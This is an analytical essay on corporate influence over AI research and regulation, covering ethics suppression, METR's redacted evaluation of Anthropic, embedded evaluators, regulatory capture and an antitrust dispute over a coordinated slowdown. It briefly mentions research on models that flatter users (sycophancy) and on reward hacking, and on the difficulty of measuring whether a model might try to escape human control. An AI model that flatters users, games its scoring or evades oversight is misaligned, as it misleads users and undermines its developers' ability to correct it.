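Leaked documents suggest that the dispute was part of a wider practice. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required those working on certain sensitive topics to consult its policy and public relations teams. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases where an ethics team still exists but loses its influence on decisions as competition grows. The paper draws on public documents about four companies, which can illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is.

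The suppression failed in Gebru's case, since FAccT published the paper in 2021 and it became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. People on Google's payroll had written much of it. Gebru had earlier been at Microsoft when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, the facial-analysis study that AI Now praises, which criticised Microsoft's product among others.

Companies employ serious critics, and at least one company has tried to stop criticism involving its main business. We can't infer much from either fact about professors who hold company grants. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that public relations staff may also vet grants to universities, but have no documents to show it.

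### Safety research and its patrons

AI safety depends even more closely on companies, and frontier AI companies employ many of its researchers. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically come with tight limits and require the company's approval before publication.

Some of the field's donors have stakes in the companies too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Coefficient Giving is one of the field's largest funders, also invested. Both men were interested in AI safety before Anthropic existed, so the investments don't show that they fund research to help the company. But a researcher who relies on their money has some reason to hesitate before criticizing Anthropic.

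Defenders of these arrangements say that nobody can examine a frontier model properly without the company's help. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla also write that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets, but they want laws to force companies to do so.

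Defenders also say that a researcher's funding does not refute her findings. This is plainly right for a single paper, and critics need the principle too. AI Now's early funding from companies makes its arguments against those companies no better or worse. Foundations built on technology fortunes, including the Omidyar Network, paid for Strauss and colleagues' study. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Funding can still bias a whole literature, because funders choose which questions get money and which results appear.

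The last argument in the defence is that company researchers publish results that make their own products look bad. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. These papers count against the idea that companies publish only favourable results. But they also gave the companies a reputation for expertise, and outsiders don't know which results stayed unpublished.

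### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, is the best-documented example of an evaluator that depends on a company for access. In autumn 2026 it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

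METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

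METR also publicly criticised Anthropic for understating, in its August risk report, how much AI was speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

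METR was clearly willing to contradict Anthropic, but this particular finding may not have hurt the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. METR (2026) gave a better sign of independence in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It's hard to see how Anthropic gained from that review, in which METR objected to, among other things, the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

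The terms of access have changed too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but they had read only the company's internal risk report. The later team saw far more but could publish much less of it. Closer access can therefore inform evaluators better and still force everyone else to take more of their findings on trust.

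Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that transparency matters so much for AI safety because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other experts can't argue with that judgement or turn it into a standard, and they can't easily tell whether friendship or a wish to keep access has influenced it.

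### Should evaluators work inside the company?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed making this kind of access routine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants every frontier AI company to host a permanent team of outside evaluators with much the same access as employees, as part of a wider plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

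In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison, pointing out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If investors in Anthropic match the salaries, he argues, the evaluators will depend on those investors. He thinks the likely result is something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

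SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify evaluators with such ties.

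Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. Unlike Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid, METR took no fee from Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Amodei asks governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, so he isn't relying on goodwill alone. Government regulators also lose staff to better-paid jobs in the industries they oversee, so putting evaluators on the public payroll would not end that problem.

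Karpf's point about enforcement is harder to answer. Until a law guarantees access, a company can end it after a bad report, and an evaluator will know this while writing. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Outside evaluators are probably still worth having, since without METR the public would have had only the August report. But a regulator that treated their approval as sufficient would be relying on people whose access the company can end.

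### How to tell bias from dependence

Medical researchers have gone further in measuring bias, because they can compare many trials of similar drugs. Young and colleagues cite reviews that found company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. The trials are often rigorous, but much of the bias comes from which results companies publish and how authors interpret them.

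Nobody has done the same for AI on a comparable scale. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) sorts papers by funder and reports that industry funded 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998. Papers funded by large companies get more citations, are more insular, and rely more on recent work. These citation patterns don't show whether funding biases results. To test for that, researchers could take a question that many teams have studied, such as whether hiring software discriminates, and sort the answers by funder. They would also need a register of planned studies, like those for clinical trials, to see which results were never published.

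The question is harder to settle for AI because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, the industry that might face regulation also controls the data that researchers need. Teams that work with a company may therefore reach milder conclusions because they want to please it, or because they have seen better evidence. A fair comparison would give the same records to teams with and without company ties. Strauss and colleagues propose a system that could supply them by requiring companies to share usage records with approved researchers and auditors.

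Evaluators such as METR produce too few reports for statistical analysis, but they could keep the draft they wrote before the company saw it. A regulator with the right to read both the draft and the published report could then check what changed and whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

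## Whether safety rules protect the companies that ask for them

A regulator would need a law giving it the power to read evaluators' drafts, and AI companies lobby over what such a law should contain. The critique's second claim is that the rules these companies ask for protect them. Stigler's theory makes this plausible for any industry, but whether a particular AI rule protects the companies depends on how the rule works.

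### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in staff, testing and legal advice. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company could sincerely support the law and still gain from it, because the cost would drive away small competitors.

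A size threshold changes the result. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the whole $10 million came from those duties, the start-up would pay nothing. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay the largest share, at 2% of revenue, twenty times the share the largest company pays. The threshold therefore protects small companies but leaves the largest ones with an advantage over mid-sized ones.

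Revenue can also be a poor measure of what a company can afford. A newcomer that wants to build a frontier model might have $20 million in revenue and $2 billion from investors. For that company, a fixed cost of $10 million is 0.5% of its funds and far less than it will spend on computing. Fixed costs are a bigger threat to small firms that adapt other companies' models, but a threshold can exempt those firms. According to Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly stresses that regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of young companies that are not working at the frontier. A chief executive who hoped to use compliance costs to shut out start-ups would argue the opposite.

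### What companies have lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. He said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups, but critics saw the proposal as a market leader asking for a barrier to entry. In Europe OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. In June Time magazine reported that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and had argued against putting general-purpose models in the AI Act's high-risk category. The AI Act was already before the European Parliament, while the US licensing proposal was far from becoming law.

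The next big fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, saying its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but "we are not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill.

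According to Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI later offered its own rules in a blueprint published in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint proposed writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework.

The main reply to the claim that companies want safety rules to protect themselves is that much of the industry's political money has gone to stopping such rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Meta set up its own committees. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

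Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its opposition is what we would expect if safety rules hurt small companies. But Meta is well established, and Brockman helps to run one of the market leaders. Meta and Brockman would have little reason to pay to defeat strict rules if they thought those rules would protect their position. Their spending is therefore strong evidence against the idea that large AI companies in general want strict rules, though it is consistent with them wanting weak ones.

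AI policy experts also seem to worry more about weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 of them about industry influence in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 academic capture, nine information management, seven media capture and seven officials' deference to high-status companies. Because the sample is small and the counts don't measure how well each channel works, they are best read as a list of things to investigate.

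### The proposal to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or for any change to competition law. The signatories included senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

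In his 12 September essay proposing embedded evaluators, Amodei also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, he thought some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman agreed with the essay the same day. Two days later he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation, and its policy chief then confirmed that joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier.

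The legal risk was real because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce. Safety is hard to use as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

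Some senators had tried to remove this risk before Amodei's essay appeared. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while it was still being negotiated.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and an injunction. As Stan explains, the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked documents. It cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. On the consumers' theory, an agreement to slow down could be illegal even if it was sincere, and they don't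 allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who earlier that month had called AI safety warnings a "hoax". It commits their companies to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The accord is voluntary and the companies were all already large, so it looks more like the weak rules that critics of capture expect than anything Congress was considering did.

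The administration was less friendly to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. (A moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out.) A narrow exemption that lets companies compare test results carries little risk to competition, but a broad one that lets them agree on how fast to improve their products removes much of the competition between them.

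On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. This had made legislation more likely.

### Three readings of the same request

Anti-monopoly critics argue that market leaders are asking for permission to stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Antitrust law gives this view considerable support. Rivals can already lobby together for a law, and companies that obey a legal limit on the pace of development haven't made an agreement with one another. They need an exemption only if they want to agree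 on the pace among themselves, which would also let them decide what to slow and for how long. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. These critics, like Khan, want public authorities to control the pace.

Deregulatory critics are just as suspicious of the companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, had warned in 2024 that regulating AI hastily would entrench Big Tech. Timothy Carney has argued since his book *The Big Ripoff* (2006) that large companies often welcome rules their smaller competitors can't afford. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".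 This reading is persuasive because a warning of catastrophe can justify almost any rule, and few people outside the companies know enough to dispute it.

Both groups of critics think the leading companies are using safety to protect their position, and both oppose an exemption. But anti-monopoly critics want a stronger government that can give the companies orders, while deregulatory critics want fewer rules, so that new competitors can weaken the leaders. Each side has a good objection to the other's remedy. Companies have more reason to capture a powerful regulator than a weak one, and removing rules would do nothing about the control of computing power, which keeps out more would-be frontier companies than any safety law does.

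The companies and many safety advocates say that competition itself is the problem. In a simple model, two companies each get a payoff of 2 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial. According to a Lawfare article on coordinated pauses, one leading company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

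This argument explains why a sincere company might keep racing, but members of a price-fixing cartel face the same payoffs. Each would gain by undercutting the others, and all of them do better if they can prevent it. Price fixing harms customers, though, while an agreement to hold back something dangerous benefits the public. A slowdown could have both effects, and the companies are poorly placed to judge the balance in their own case.

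AI companies may also need less legal help than they suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says that several existing routes let them work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Specialists have not settled the question. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors to debate whether existing law is enough or such cooperation needs special protection.

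### Can the critique fail?

Critics have treated almost every position that companies take as a sign of capture. They said OpenAI was avoiding regulation when it opposed SB 1047, and that Altman was shutting out rivals when he asked for licences. If opposing a rule and supporting one both count as capture, then a company's position can't be evidence for or against the critique.

The critique can be turned into testable predictions. Suppose a company prefers no rule to a mild rule, and a mild rule to a strict one. It will oppose the mild rule when the alternative is no rule, but support it once a strict rule looks likely. Ochigame described this pattern in facial recognition. If it holds for AI safety, companies should become more supportive of legislation as strict laws become more likely, and the bills they write should be weaker than the ones they would replace. A company that backed a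 strict rule, binding on itself, when any law was otherwise unlikely would contradict the critique's predictions.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 comes fairly close to a counterexample to the capture critique, because the likely alternative to the bill was no law. But its support was lukewarm and came only after legislators had amended the bill, partly at its request.

A company's motives are hard to establish even with good evidence, and a selfish company can propose a good law. It is more useful to judge the rule by whom it binds, who enforces it, and whether the company that asked for it would be worse off under it.

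### Anthropic's October draft and November principles

On 16 October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

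*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

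The draft fits the prediction well. It was weaker than the bill already in Congress, and Hashim writes that stronger state laws were imminent. His other explanation is that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection from arbitrary orders. That is an understandable reason to want a court involved, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law.

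Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out much stricter principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and limits on capability. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the details, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages on state law and liability.

| | October draft | November principles |
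|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government or licensed third parties |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The testing system, which could block both release and internal training |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

The principles would bind only companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic, so their compliance costs would not shut out small start-ups. However, Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would cost Anthropic very little and would slow the Chinese companies whose open models limit what American companies can charge. There are serious security arguments for these controls, but they are the part of his programme that most clearly helps Anthropic against its rivals.

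Enforcement has improved the most since the October draft. Outsiders could stop a company from training a model as well as from selling it, and Amodei says obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Congress would still have to decide who licenses the testers and who pays them. If the companies choose and pay the testers, the rules would again have much of that draft's weakness.

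It is harder to say whether Anthropic would lose. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. If every frontier company waits equally long, the leader progresses more slowly but stays ahead, and all of them avoid some of the cost of racing. Capability limits would hurt the leader more, because it would reach them first and the others could catch up while it waited. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and if so, capability limits would go against its commercial interest.

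Anthropic has also accepted some competitive disadvantages that no law required. Parekh reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

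Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself, while the shortest period it wants in law is 60 days. It may lengthen its own period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day period hopelessly inadequate. We would expect this gap from a company that fears falling behind if it waits alone, but also from one that wants to hold its rivals back.

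Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the plan to cost the company much. They may instead have been pleased that a serious accident had become less likely. Anthropic calls its voluntary steps experiments, which means it can drop them if they become expensive. It could not drop a legal requirement that way, so the wording of its next draft bill will be better evidence of what it is willing to give up.
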